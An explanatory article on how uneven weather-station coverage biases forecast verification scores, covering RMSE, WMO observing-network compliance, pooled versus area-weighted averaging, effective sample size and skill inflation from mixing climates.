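# Uneven weather station coverage and the verification of forecasts in sparsely observed regions

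## How forecasts are scored and where the weather stations are

Forecast verification measures how good weather forecasts were by comparing them with the weather that followed. National weather services verify their forecasts every day to find faults in a model and to decide whether a new version is better than the old one. Developers of machine-learning models, which are trained on decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics, score their forecasts in much the same way and against the same records.

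Much of what we know about the weather near the ground comes from in-situ stations, which are fixed sites, such as an airport or a weather service's enclosure, that measure the weather where they stand. These stations are dense in the United States, western Europe and Japan, and sparse across most of Africa, South America and the interior of Asia. The open ocean has almost none. A model's average error over all the world's stations is usually labelled "global", but it mostly describes the regions with many stations. It is a much poorer description of sparsely observed regions, meaning those with few stations for their area or whose stations seldom report or share their data.

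### Scoring a forecast at a station

A forecast model covers the globe with a grid and computes one value of temperature, wind and so on for each grid point. Stations almost never sit on a grid point. The first step is therefore to work out what the model forecast for the station's own position, usually by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four surrounding grid points in which nearer points count for more. If the station lies a fraction *a* of the way from the western points to the eastern ones, and a fraction *b* of the way from the southern points to the northern ones, the interpolated forecast is

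f = (1 − a)(1 − b) × SW + a(1 − b) × SE + (1 − a)b × NW + ab × NE

Suppose a forecast started at midnight gives noon temperatures of 18 °C at the south-western point, 19 °C at the south-eastern, 17 °C at the north-western and 18 °C at the north-eastern, with *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.5. The interpolated forecast is 17.9 °C. At noon the station reports 20.4 °C. The error is −2.5 degrees, and its square is 6.25. Squaring removes the sign, so warm and cold errors cannot cancel. It also gives large errors more weight, so one error of five degrees counts as much as twenty-five errors of one degree.

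The verifier does the same at every other station and on every other date, averages the squares, and takes the square root to get back to degrees. This is the root mean square error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √[ (1/N) × Σ (forecast − observation)² ]

With three reports and errors of −2.5, 1.0 and 0.5 degrees, the squared errors average 2.5 and the RMSE is about 1.6 degrees. N is the number of reports, and the formula doesn't account for where the stations are or how much of the Earth each one represents.

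The forecast in the example had a lead time of twelve hours, meaning it looked twelve hours ahead. Verifiers compute a separate RMSE for each lead time because errors grow as a forecast runs on. *WeatherReal* (Jin, Weyn and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of quality-checked station records built at Microsoft for comparing forecast models. It proposes a standard test with two forecasts a day throughout 2023, scored every six hours out to seven days. The temperature test uses 12,901 stations, which would give about 9.4 million pairs of forecast and report at each lead time if every station reported whenever the test needed it, but many do not.

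Verifiers judge how useful a forecast was by its skill, the improvement over a simple reference forecast such as the long-term average for the date. One common form is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's RMSE to the reference's. Where temperatures swing widely and the long-term average has an RMSE of 5 degrees, a forecast with an RMSE of 2 degrees has a skill of 0.6. On a tropical coast where the average has an RMSE of only 2.2 degrees, the same forecast error gives a skill of 0.09, which is so little improvement that a small error there is not, by itself, evidence of a good forecast.

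Part of the measured error arises because a grid value is an average over a box perhaps 30 km across, whereas a thermometer measures the air in one spot. This is called the representativeness error, and on broken terrain it can be much larger than all other errors. A forecast could therefore be right for the box and still score very badly at the station. Jin and colleagues give the example of Skyros, a Greek island, where the station reached 44.0 °C on 26 July 2023. ERA5, the gridded record of past weather that most researchers use, had a maximum of 31.6 °C for the same place and day. Some of that 12.4-degree gap may be error in ERA5 itself. But through the second half of the month, ERA5's daily temperature range there mostly stayed within 3 degrees, while the station's often exceeded 10. A range as small as ERA5's is about what one would expect of a grid box that is largely sea.

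Differences in elevation cause a similar problem. The model smooths out mountains and valleys, so its surface is seldom at the station's true elevation, and pressure falls quickly with height. Jin and colleagues found that correcting for elevation would reduce the surface pressure mismatch between ERA5 and the stations by a factor of about ten.

Station reports also contain errors. Instruments age, sensors fail and maintenance disturbs them, as Dahoui, English and colleagues explain in *Behind every forecast* (2026), an account of how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) monitors its data. Verifiers therefore filter the reports before using them, and the filtering works better where stations are dense. One of the WeatherReal checks compares a station with its neighbours, and requires at least three within 300 km and 500 m of elevation. In August 2023 one station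 recorded a sudden jump in pressure that did not appear in ERA5. All eight of its neighbours recorded the same change, so the reading was kept. An isolated station has no neighbours to confirm a reading that is surprising but real, which leaves agreement with ERA5 as the main outside check.

### Analyses, the other reference

Forecasts are commonly scored against either station reports or an analysis, which is a gridded estimate of the state of the atmosphere at a given moment. Forecasting centres already produce analyses as starting points for their forecasts.

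Forecasting centres produce an analysis by data assimilation, which combines observations with a short model forecast. This forecast, called the background, provides a complete, physically consistent picture of the atmosphere. For each observation from satellites, aircraft, balloons, ships and ground stations, the system computes the difference between the observed value and the background value at that time and place. It then adjusts the background towards the observations by an amount that depends on the estimated reliability of both. The result is the analysis, which is the starting point for the next forecast, and the cycle repeats.

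A reanalysis is a long series of analyses of past weather made with one fixed system, so that changes in the model over the years are not mistaken for changes in the weather. The ERA5 reanalysis, which ECMWF made with its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), has a grid spacing of a quarter of a degree. According to Jin and colleagues, most machine-learned weather models were both trained and tested on ERA5.

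An analysis has a value at every grid point, even in the middle of the Pacific, and it averages over a grid box just as the forecast does, so verifying against it avoids most of the representativeness problem. But where observations are scarce, the analysis is based on little except the model's own short forecast.

Dahoui and colleagues point out that observations give the model its starting point and later help forecasters check the forecast's accuracy. A missing station may therefore make the forecast worse, and it also leaves forecasters poorly placed to notice.

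### A census of stations

The WeatherReal records provide one of the clearest recent counts of who measures what. The public version draws on the Integrated Surface Database, which the US National Centers for Environmental Information compile from more than 100 sources, including routine reports from national weather services and airports. The second version comes from Synoptic Data, a company that gathers reports from hundreds of public and private networks. The table gives the number of stations with temperature records in 2023, grouped by how often they usually reported.

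| Usual interval between temperature reports | Public set | Commercial set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8,655 | 42,038 |
| 3 hours | 2,913 | 6,291 |
| 6 hours | 419 | 518 |
| 12 hours | 125 | 124 |
| 24 hours | 477 | 3,699 |
| Irregular | 312 | 655 |
| Total | 12,901 | 53,325 |

Stations in the public set are concentrated in the United States (especially the eastern half), western and southern Europe, East Asia (especially Japan), and the south-eastern coast of Australia. Jin and colleagues describe South America, central Africa and the Tibetan Plateau as "severely lacking" in stations.

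Weather stations tend to report more often where they are more densely spaced. Stations in the United States, Europe and Japan mostly report every hour, those in China, Central Asia and Russia generally every three hours, and those in India, South America and Africa less often still. This widens the gap in data between regions, because an hourly station sends 24 reports a day and a three-hourly one sends eight. Hourly stations make up two thirds of the public set, but they would send nearly nine tenths of the temperature reports if every station kept to its usual interval. How far this tilts a score depends on the test, since an hourly station counts for more than a three-hourly one if the test uses every hour, but the same if it samples every six hours.

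Station coverage is worse for rain than for temperature. Only 9,600 stations in the public set recorded rain, and only 3,871 of those did so hourly. In the commercial set, 34,214 stations recorded rain, but more than half of them reported it once a day. The number of stations that can be used to check the timing of a tropical downpour is therefore far smaller than the total station counts.

The commercial set has four times as many stations as the public one, but it leans further towards the places that were already dense. The extra data therefore makes an average more precise without making it more global. Many of the added stations come from networks such as the Citizen Weather Observer Program, in which volunteers, mainly in the United States, contribute readings from their own instruments. More than 21,000 of the hourly temperature stations, about half of all the hourly stations in the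 set, are in the 48 contiguous states, which cover roughly a twentieth of the world's land. Jin and colleagues note the set's heavy bias towards the United States and suspect that it adds noise to their wind scores.

### The minimum network, and how much of it exists

In 2021 the members of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency through which national weather services cooperate, agreed on a standard for adequate coverage when they established the Global Basic Observing Network (GBON). It is a minimum set of observations that every member has committed to make and share.

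The rule, as reproduced by EUCOS (the joint observing programme of the European weather services), requires land stations to be no more than 200 km apart and to report pressure, temperature, humidity, wind, precipitation and, where it applies, snow depth every hour. Members "should" aim for 100 km. For upper-air stations, which send up balloons carrying instruments, WMO's *Africa Increases Designation of GBON Stations* gives a looser requirement of 500 km between stations, with data exchanged every 12 hours.

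Gaps in coverage come more from where weather stations are placed than from a shortage of them. At a spacing of 200 km, there is one station for every 40,000 square kilometres, so an even grid over all the world's land, including Antarctica, would need roughly 4,000 stations at most. Germany would need about nine and Africa about 760. The public WeatherReal set has more than three times as many stations as the global grid would need, and its hourly stations alone would be enough to cover the land twice.

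Even so, compliance is low. WMO's *Early Warnings for All* (2025) reports that 9% of members fully met the GBON requirements in the second quarter of 2025, while 29% met the surface requirements and 12% met the upper-air requirements. About half of the members were sharing data from at least one compliant station, up from 37% two years earlier. Luxembourg counts as much as Brazil in these percentages, so they cannot be read as shares of the Earth's surface.

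The regional figures are less complete but show a similar pattern. None of the least developed countries fully complied in 2025, though the number of compliant stations in them had risen from 21 to 71 in two years. The Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF) is a United Nations fund that pays for stations in poor countries. Its *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026) gives a baseline in which only 9% of the surface stations and 13% of the upper-air stations that GBON requires in least developed countries and small island states were reporting to the standard. The report counts seven reporting surface stations across 39 fragile and conflict-affected states, presumably meaning stations that report to the standard.

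WMO's *Closing the gaps in the observing network* reports that Germany has more GBON-compliant stations than all of Africa. Africa is about 85 times the size of Germany, so Germany's density of compliant stations is at least 85 times higher. This ratio only covers compliant stations, which must report hourly. Africa also has many stations that report every three or six hours, or only by day. Verifiers can still use these, but less often.

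Records from a separate network give some idea of the trend. The Global Climate Observing System (GCOS) asks selected stations for one climate summary a month, which is much less work than sending hourly weather reports. GCOS received all twelve summaries for 2023 from 23% of the 155 African stations on its list. The share had been 23% in 2011, 40% in 2016 and 30% in 2022, so there was no lasting improvement. In the Pacific, GCOS (2026) recorded 246 (51%) of the 480 monthly reports due from 40 stations between April 2025 and March 2026.

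Jin and colleagues map the shortage of stations in South America but don't quantify it. Meteorological Technology International, a trade magazine, lists the west of Latin America with Africa and parts of the Pacific among the main gaps in surface and upper-air observations. The Andes run through the west, and mountain weather changes over short distances, so stations at a given spacing capture less of it than they would on the plains.

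GBON compliance figures come from a monitoring tool that ECMWF and WMO developed together. *Building tomorrow's weather and climate observing systems* (Bormann, Healy and colleagues, 2026) shows the tool's map for 28 October 2026, which marks each GBON station as compliant, reporting less than it should, or not reporting. The figures need some care because the tool depends on correct registration. In *GBON compliance*, on a WMO user forum, von Löwis described a balloon station in Iceland that disappeared from the tool in May 2024, and one in Slovakia that disappeared in March 2025 while still operating and sending data.

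The opposite error is also possible. WMO reports that many African countries have now designated more stations for GBON than the required minimum, but designation only puts a station on the list. According to WMO, many members could meet the surface standard by assigning existing stations or reporting more often. A low compliance figure can therefore reflect quite different problems for verification: a lack of stations, broken instruments, infrequent reporting or incomplete paperwork.

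### Why the coverage is uneven

Jin and colleagues report that terrain, population density and economic resources influence where stations stand and how often they report. People put weather stations at airports, in towns and on farms because they want to know the weather there and somebody can look after the equipment. Deserts, rainforests and high plateaus have few such places.

The cost of a station network grows with the area it has to cover, while a country's ability to pay for it grows with its economy. WMO therefore expects trouble with GBON in countries with low national income per unit of surface area, which are not necessarily the poorest countries. Chad covers about thirty times the area of the Netherlands, and its economy is a small fraction of the size of the Dutch economy. At 200 km spacing, Chad would need about 32 stations, while the Netherlands could manage with one.

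Over a third of WMO's members spend more than 60% of their weather service's resources on staff, and nearly a third report having no funds to upgrade infrastructure or services.

Stations are also harder to maintain than to buy. Between 2023 and 2025 WMO found that only 15% of its members had full capacity to maintain, calibrate and quality-check their networks. Nearly a quarter had very little or none, as did 43% of members in Africa. The result is silent stations, which are registered and installed but send no data. About 17% of members told WMO that more than half of their stations were out of operation. A UNFCCC presentation, written when GBON was still a proposal, concluded that extra stations were unlikely to bring long-term benefits to the region it covered as long as nobody planned for sustained operation and the region had no calibration facilities. Poor maintenance could also explain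 the flat record of the African climate stations, although that record does not distinguish broken instruments from unsent messages.

SOFF's report on its own projects describes several practical problems. In the Pacific, crews found unexploded Second World War munitions at construction sites, and every purchase took longer because of the region's remoteness. Floods damaged existing stations in Cabo Verde in August 2025. At Chicualacuala in Mozambique, the planned site turned out to be in the shadow of a 15-metre building. Although none of these problems is fundamental, each can delay a project by months.

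Reports from a station must then reach other countries. Hourly reports through the night are difficult where an observer still reads the instruments by eye, and only a third of WMO's members have automated more than three quarters of their stations. Reports must also travel through the WMO Information System, the network weather services use to exchange data, in a format that the receiving computers can read. Many weather services in the south-west Pacific have difficulty with this step, according to GCOS (2026), and Australia's Bureau of Meteorology is working to improve its part in operating a regional centre for the system, with new infrastructure due in the 2026/27 financial year. In November 2026 WMO's infrastructure commission approved technical regulations for the system's new version. WMO (2026) quotes the commission's president, Michel Jean, on data "delayed, distorted, interrupted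 or lost because of incompatible formats or standards". Repairing the link can be enough to make a difference, as in Rwanda, which went from one compliant station to four after engineers upgraded existing stations and connected them to the new system.

Finally, some institutions do not share all the data they collect. WMO describes fragmented networks in the Andean countries, with weak sharing between national institutions and thin coverage in remote areas. Elsewhere, some weather services do not exchange their observations internationally, or do not do so often enough.

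Data sharing by surface stations has improved. WMO reports that between 2019 and 2024 the number of surface stations sharing data through its system rose by 18.3%, the number of daily observations by 65.8%, and the average number of daily reports per station by 66.6%. These figures are inconsistent, since 18% more stations each sending two thirds more reports would nearly double the total, but all three show an increase. WMO credits automatic stations, the new exchange technology and members' adoption of its data policy.

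Verification suffers less when observations are not shared than when they are never made. A report that arrives a month late is useless for starting a forecast, but it can still be used to check whether the forecast was right, if someone kept the report and is willing to share it.

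## How an average over stations comes to describe the best-observed regions

Uneven station coverage biases an average score only when forecast accuracy varies with the number of stations. A short formula gives the size of this bias.

### How large the bias is

The score that counts every report equally is the pooled score. The score that counts equal areas of the Earth's surface equally is the area-weighted score. They are easiest to compare as mean square errors (MSE), before the verifier takes the root. Let *n* be the number of stations per unit of area at some place, and *e*² the squared forecast error there, averaged over many forecasts. If all stations report equally often, each place enters the pooled score in proportion to *n*:

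pooled MSE = mean(n × e²) / mean(n)

Both means run over area. The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means, so mean(n × e²) equals mean(n) × mean(e²) + Cov(n, e²). Dividing by mean(n) gives

pooled MSE − area-weighted MSE = Cov(n, e²) / mean(n)

The difference is zero if squared error is uncorrelated with station density. If errors are smaller where stations are dense, the covariance is negative and the pooled score understates the average squared error over the whole area. The pooled score overstates it when errors are larger where stations are dense.

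A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The bias is therefore the product of the correlation between density and squared error, the standard deviation of squared error, and the ratio of the standard deviation of density to its mean. The total number of stations isn't a factor, so doubling every country's network would leave the bias unchanged. Adding stations mainly where there are already plenty, as the commercial WeatherReal set does, raises the ratio and can make the bias larger.

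In a hypothetical comparison, two models forecast the weather in two regions of equal area, one with 9,000 stations and the other with 1,000. Model A is slightly better than Model B in the region with more stations and much worse in the other.

| RMSE in degrees | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dense region (9,000 stations) | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Sparse region (1,000 stations) | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Pooled, one report per station | 2.12 | 2.14 |
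| Pooled, hourly and six-hourly reports | 2.02 | 2.11 |
| Area-weighted | 2.55 | 2.31 |

Model A's squared errors are 4 and 9. Their area mean is 6.5, but the pooled mean is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 9 = 4.5, a gap of −2. The formula gives the same result. The densities lie 4,000 above and below their mean of 5,000, and the corresponding squared errors lie 2.5 below and above theirs, so the covariance is −10,000, and dividing by 5,000 gives −2. For model B the gap is only −0.74, because its errors differ less between the regions. As a result, A has the lower pooled error by two hundredths of a degree, but B has the lower area-weighted error by about a quarter of a degree. A has the lower error only if the dense region has more than 87% of the weight.

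Differences in reporting frequency add to the imbalance. If stations report every hour in the dense region and every six hours in the sparse one, and the verifier scores every report, the dense region produces 216,000 reports a day and the sparse one 4,000, a ratio of 54 to 1. Model A's pooled RMSE falls to 2.02 although its forecasts are the same. Sampling both regions every six hours brings the ratio back to 9 to 1.

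Rules requiring complete data can reduce a sparse region's weight in the average, even to zero. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026), which presents a machine-learned model called GEM-2, scores daily averages at stations and requires at least 20 valid hourly readings for each day. The requirement is reasonable, because a daily mean from a few readings can be badly off. But stations that report every three hours can never meet it, which excludes most stations in China, Central Asia and Russia. In the example, the same rule would remove the sparse region and give model A an RMSE of 2.0.

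### Which way it runs

Climatologists who average temperature and rainfall over continents have the same problem, and their experiments show that it is hard to guess whether the average will be too high or too low. In *Influence of Spatially Variable Instrument Networks on Climatic Averages*, Willmott, Robeson and Feddema (1991) treated a map of average temperature built from 17,986 land stations as the truth. For each year since the 1880s, they read the map only at the places where a standard climate archive had a station that year, interpolated those values to a grid and averaged over the land. They used the same map for every year, so the average changed only because the stations did. With the early networks of fewer than 500 stations, the average was wrong by as much as 0.6 °C. With the larger, later networks, it settled about 0.2 °C too high.

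For rainfall, the direction of the error depended on the continent. Willmott, Robeson and Feddema (1994), in *Estimating Continental and Terrestrial Precipitation Averages from Rain-Gauge Networks*, drew 50 random networks at each of several densities from a collection of more than 24,000 gauges. At the lowest density, which gives Africa 73 gauges, the median network overstated the continent's annual rainfall by 140 mm, because African gauges cluster on moist coasts and highlands and are scarce in the deserts. The networks understated South America's rainfall, often by 200 mm, because the very wet Amazon basin had hardly any gauges. These errors tended to cancel, so the average for all land could be fairly accurate even when the continental averages were not. The map used as the reference for true rainfall also came from gauges, and may itself overstate African rainfall because the Sahara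 has too few of them.

The same holds for squared forecast error as for rainfall. An uneven network can make the average score either too favorable or too harsh. Jin and colleagues found that ERA5 temperatures differed most from station readings at high elevations, both in western North America, which has many stations by world standards, and from Central Asia to western China, which has few. Forecasts in the humid tropics can have a low RMSE but very little skill, so pooling stations could well overstate both the temperature RMSE and the skill for the land surface as a whole.

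The effect appears in *Intercomparison of global model precipitation forecast skill in 2010/11* (Haiden, Rodwell and colleagues, 2012), an ECMWF study that scored rainfall forecasts from five global models against gauges at about 4,500 stations. One of the scores covers everything beyond 30 degrees from the equator, in both hemispheres. It is much better in the northern winter than in the northern summer, because summer showers are harder to forecast than the broad rain bands of winter. The opposite seasons in the south don't cancel this difference, because about 3,200 of the stations are in the north, which has far more land, and only about 150 are in the south. Although the average gives less weight to stations in crowded areas, the seasonal swing is still about 0.2 on a scale where a perfect forecast scores 1, roughly four times the largest usual difference between models. A forecaster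 in Argentina or New Zealand would learn very little from this score about how forecast skill changes with the local seasons.

### Why thousands of stations can be a small sample

A single station can appear in the Integrated Surface Database under several identifiers. Jin and colleagues merged such records because duplicates would further skew the weights of different regions. They looked for pairs of records with similar positions, elevations and names, or with an identifier in common, and merged a pair if at least 70% of the simultaneous readings agreed. One site had three identifiers: the first had readings for the whole of 2023, the second had nearly identical readings with a gap from April to October, and the third filled the gap. Without the merger, that site would have counted about twice all year.

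Stations that really are separate can still repeat one another. If a model brings a cold front through six hours late, the forecast is wrong at every station along the front. A thousand stations there supply a thousand errors, but they come from one mistake. Statisticians describe this with the effective sample size, the number of independent values that would give an equally precise average. If *N* squared errors have the same variance, and the average correlation between pairs of them is ρ, then

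effective sample size = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With 9,000 stations and an average correlation of only 0.01, the effective sample size for one forecast is 99. Adding more stations of the same kind would not increase it much, because its upper limit is 1/ρ, which here is 100. A verifier who treated the 9,000 errors as independent would calculate a confidence interval about nine and a half times too narrow, and might then conclude that one model is better than another without enough evidence.

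Errors also persist from one day to the next. Gilleland, Hering and colleagues (2018) observe in *Testing the tests* that most traditional statistical tests for choosing between two forecasts don't account for such features of weather data.

Haiden and colleagues accounted for the correlation between stations by using days rather than stations as the unit of analysis. For each day, they took the difference between two models' average scores. They removed the seasonal trend and then built 1,000 artificial records by drawing blocks of ten days at random from the real one. The spread of the results gave the confidence interval. Since all the stations for a given day stay together, the interval reflects the correlation between them. The sample size is therefore 319 days instead of some 860,000 daily rainfall totals, which would greatly overstate the amount of independent data.

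However, a correct interval does not remove the bias. It shows how much the pooled score might have varied under different weather with the same network, so the regions' weights would not have changed. In the example with two models, enough days of data would establish that A has the lower pooled RMSE, even though B is the better model over the area.

### Skill that comes from mixing climates

Scores for events, such as whether more than 5 mm of rain falls in a day, can go wrong in another way when the stations have different climates. A common one is the equitable threat score. The verifier counts hits (the event was forecast and happened), misses and false alarms, and works out how many hits a random forecast would have had by chance:

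score = (hits − chance hits) / (hits + misses + false alarms − chance hits)

A perfect forecast scores 1 and a random one should score 0.

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two small islands whose weather nobody can predict, so forecasters draw a temperature at random from each island's own climate. The average temperature is one standard deviation above zero on the warm island and one below zero on the cold island, and the event being forecast is a temperature above zero. It happens on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one. Random forecasts then produce hits in about 37% of all cases, misses in 13% and false alarms in 13%. Across both islands, the event happens half the time and forecasters predict it half the time, so the pooled figures imply that only 25% of cases would be hits by chance. The resulting score is about 0.3, although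 it would be zero on either island alone, and the difference comes entirely from forecasters knowing which island is warmer.

Pooling can also give two places very unequal weight when they supply the same number of reports. In a second version of the experiment, forecasts were useless on one island, where the event happened on 2% of days, and good on the other, where it happened on 26%. The islands scored about 0 and 0.53, for a plain average of 0.27. The pooled score was 0.50, because more than 98% of the hits came from the island with good forecasts. A pooled rain score therefore gives more weight to places where it often rains, as well as to places with many gauges.

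The effect is large in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored one- to two-day forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain over the United States for 25 winters. The pooled score was about 0.415. When they sorted the grid points into six classes by how often such rain falls, scored each class separately and averaged the results, weighted by the number of points in each class, the score dropped to about 0.28. About a third of the apparent skill had come from mixing climates within a single country. In their experience, pooling exaggerates skill more often than it understates it. Pooling also makes models harder to tell apart, because it inflates the scores of good and mediocre models by the same amount.

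RMSE uses no reference forecast, so models gain no credit of this kind from it. They can gain it from a skill score derived from RMSE if the verifier uses one average for all stations as the reference. Measured against a single world-average temperature, any model would show very high skill just for forecasting that Siberia is colder than Singapore. Giving each station its own reference solves this problem. SEEPS (Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space), the rainfall score that Haiden and colleagues used, does this by setting the boundary between light and heavy rain from each station's own records. The boundary is typically between 2 and 20 mm a day, depending on the place and the month. Hamill and Juras also recommend that verifiers score the climatological forecast itself to check that its skill is zero.

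### Checking reports from isolated stations

Station reports have to be checked for reliability before they are averaged. The check that Jin and colleagues apply compares each station with up to two of its nearest suitable neighbours in each quarter of the compass. A neighbour is suitable only if its record overlaps the station's by at least a third. If the comparisons with two thirds of these neighbours give the same result, either that a reading is out of line or that it is fine, the check accepts that result.

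This check needs three suitable neighbours within 300 km, so whether a station can have it depends sharply on spacing. On flat land, a station in a square grid has eight neighbours within range if the stations are 200 km apart, the widest spacing that GBON allows, but none if they are 310 km apart.

The last check compares the station with ERA5. For temperature, dew point and pressure, it takes a year of differences between the two, fits a bell curve to them, and searches outwards from the edges of the curve for a gap. It deletes any readings beyond the gap. The check is fairly lenient with stations that often differ from ERA5, because their differences form a broad curve without gaps. But because it removes rare, large differences, it can also delete real extremes that ERA5 missed. When tropical storm Talim reached Zhanjiang in southern China in July 2023, the pressure at the station fell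 to about 975 hPa, some 10 hPa below ERA5, and the check marked the reading as an error. Jin and colleagues added a rule to restore such readings when the pressure falls and rises smoothly on either side of the minimum.

A further step deals with stations whose readings fall into separate groups, perhaps because a sensor broke. It keeps the group closest to ERA5, even if that group is smaller. At one station it accepted only the 15% of sea-level pressure readings that came from the first months of the year. That was very probably right, but the rule depends on how accurate ERA5 is at that location, and ERA5 is least constrained where stations are few.

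The checks removed about 1% of the data, and when Jin and colleagues inspected the results by hand, the vast majority of the deletions were justified. But because RMSE squares the errors, even a few wrong deletions would change it a lot. In a worst case, a forecast might have an RMSE of 2.0 degrees on 99% of reports and miss the remaining 1%, all real extremes, by 10 degrees. Its true RMSE would be 2.23, but deleting the extremes would lower it to 2.0. This would most benefit models that resemble ERA5, which include nearly all the machine-learned ones. The opposite error can also occur. A faulty instrument with no neighbours can stay in the data as long as its readings don't stray too far from ERA5, and its errors are then counted as the forecast's. I don't expect the two effects to balance, and nobody can tell which is larger at a station with no others nearby. Wind, rain and cloud reports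 avoid the problem only because they go through neither check.

### The same forecasts on two sets of stations

WeatherReal is a rare study that scores the same forecasts on two different sets of stations. Jin and colleagues compared Aurora, a machine-learned model from Microsoft, with two physics-based models, ECMWF's IFS and the American Global Forecast System (GFS), first on the public set of stations and then on the commercial one. Their provisional results for the public set, averaged over lead times up to seven days, were as follows.

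| RMSE, public set | Aurora | IFS | GFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (degrees) | 2.42 | 2.77 | 3.17 |
| Wind speed (m/s) | 2.19 | 2.25 | 2.46 |
| Sea-level pressure (hPa) | 2.94 | 3.10 | 3.48 |

Errors were noticeably higher on the commercial set for all three quantities, but the ranking barely changed. Aurora still had the lowest errors, except on pressure for about the first four days, when it matched the IFS. Its advantage on temperature was smaller at short lead times.

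The higher errors count against the idea that more American stations produce a more flattering score, but they don't refute it, because more than the geography changed. The commercial set includes volunteers' instruments, some of them poorly placed, and Jin and colleagues did not apply their own quality control to it. They suggest noisier data as one cause of the errors. They also suspect that models do less well in places from which data assimilation receives few observations. That may be true of some remote parts of the American West, but it fits poorly with a set whose extra stations are mostly in the United States, one of the best-observed countries in the world.

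The stable ranking is good evidence that Aurora's lead does not depend on a particular collection of instruments. It is weak evidence about sparsely observed regions, because both sets give those regions very little weight. Likewise, in the two-model example, changing the weights from 9-to-1 to 54-to-1 extends A's lead, even though B is still the better model by area.

Small differences in error over the rest of the land could reverse the ranking of Aurora and the IFS. Suppose the public scores cover only a quarter of the land. Weighted by area, the IFS would overtake Aurora on temperature if its RMSE in the other three quarters were 3.0 degrees and Aurora's were 3.1. For wind, 2.50 against 2.52 m/s would be enough. Nothing in the WeatherReal results suggests that this happens, but the results would be the same if it did.

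Microsoft's consumer forecast, which uses station observations to correct the IFS and other data, did better than all three models on temperature and wind in the public set. It covered too few of the commercial set's locations for a second test. Its lead is probably the hardest to extend to unobserved places, because its corrections came from station observations and it was also tested at stations.

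Scoring regions separately is a more direct way to find out whether a result depends on one dense network. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) does this for a system that produces forecasts directly from observations, comparing it with Aardvark, an earlier system of the same kind, at stations in the United States, Europe, West Africa and the Pacific. The new system's forecasts were more useful for decisions about unusually high or low temperatures and winds, even in places where their average was not more accurate than Aardvark's forecast. The paper concludes that this gain did not come from any single, densely observed network, which a pooled score could not have shown, whichever stations it included.

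### Area, people or users

Calling the pooled score biased assumes that equal areas should count equally, which is a debatable choice. Few people live in the Sahara or on the Greenland ice sheet, and one could argue that a score should give more weight to Lagos or Dhaka than to an equal area of empty desert.

The covariance formula still works if forecasts are scored by population instead of area. The means are then taken over people, and *n* becomes the number of stations per person. The pooled score doesn't match a population-weighted average either, because the contiguous United States supplies about half of the commercial set's hourly stations but has only about 4% of the world's population. In the example, model B wins under any weighting that gives the sparse region more than 13% of the total. If a third of the people lived there, weighting by population and weighting by area would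 both favor model B, while the pooled score would not.

Masi and Balestriero (2025), in *SAFE*, criticise global averages for ignoring where people live and how rich they are. Their software splits a model's errors by country, region, income group, and land or water, and accuracy differed between groups in every machine-learned model they tested. They call a model fair if its RMSE is the same in every group. That definition is hard to accept for temperature, which varies much more in Kazakhstan than in Singapore. A model with the same RMSE in both would be doing an excellent job in Kazakhstan and a poor one in Singapore. Equal skill relative to each country's climatology would be a better aim.

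Loveday and Hertneky (2025), in *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts*, argue that the right way to verify a forecast depends on how people use it. Someone checking a phone wants the right value for one spot, whereas a meteorologist may want a realistic pattern of storms and not mind if it is slightly out of place. They tested a global machine-learned model and an American high-resolution model at American stations only, which is reasonable for helping American forecasters choose between them. An airline could likewise justify an average over airports. Microsoft collects weather reports from users of its weather service, including more than 6,000 in one day from the area around Hurricane Idalia in August 2023. A score based on such reports would represent Microsoft's customers fairly well. Problems arise when someone labels such a score "global" and a weather service in Chad or Bolivia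 uses it to choose a model.

The choice of region can decide a comparison, but so can the choice of reference data, variables and scoring method, as Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*. They averaged over all land except Antarctica, weighting by area, and varied the scoring method. ECMWF's physics-based model tended to come first when they scored only the occasions when a record was broken, while the machine-learned models generally did better when the score also penalised false alarms. Both results are correct, but the scoring methods measure different aspects of forecast performance.

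Unlike weighting by people or users, weighting by area doesn't depend on who is asking. It is the natural choice for testing how well a model represents the atmosphere, since errors over the ocean can reach a populated coast a few days later. But Haiden and colleagues point out that land makes up only about 30% of the Earth's surface, so scores from land stations reflect a model's accuracy for the weather people experience much better than its accuracy over the whole planet. An area-weighted score for the whole Earth would have to give the sea about 70% of the weight, and there are almost no stations there.

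## Whether forecasts are less accurate where stations are few

A pooled score makes the world's forecasts look too good if errors are larger where stations are few, and too bad if they are smaller there. Temperature errors in degrees are often smaller in the tropics, where stations are sparse, but tropical forecasts are usually much worse relative to how much the temperature varies. Several studies have found large gaps in accuracy between regions or between rich and poor countries, but it is much less clear how much of these gaps comes from missing stations.

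### Error in degrees and skill

In much of the humid tropics, the temperature on one day is very like the temperature on the next. Suppose it varies around its long-term average by 1 K at a tropical station and by 5 K at a mid-latitude one. (Both figures are standard deviations, and a kelvin is the same size as a Celsius degree.) The forecast has an RMSE of 0.9 K in the tropics and 2 K in the mid-latitudes. A forecaster who always gave the long-term average would have a mean square error equal to the variance, so a natural measure of skill is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's mean square error to the variance:

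tropical skill = 1 − 0.9² / 1² = 0.19

mid-latitude skill = 1 − 2² / 5² = 0.84

The tropical forecast has less than half the error and less than a quarter of the skill. (The ratio of RMSEs used earlier would give 0.10 and 0.60.)

One network can therefore bias two scores in opposite directions. Suppose the two regions have equal areas, but nine tenths of the stations are in the mid-latitudes.

| | Tropics | Mid-latitudes | Average over stations | Average over area |
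|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE (K) | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.92 | 1.55 |
| Skill | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.52 |

Averaging over stations rather than over the area makes the forecasts' error in degrees look about 25% larger and their skill look 50% higher.

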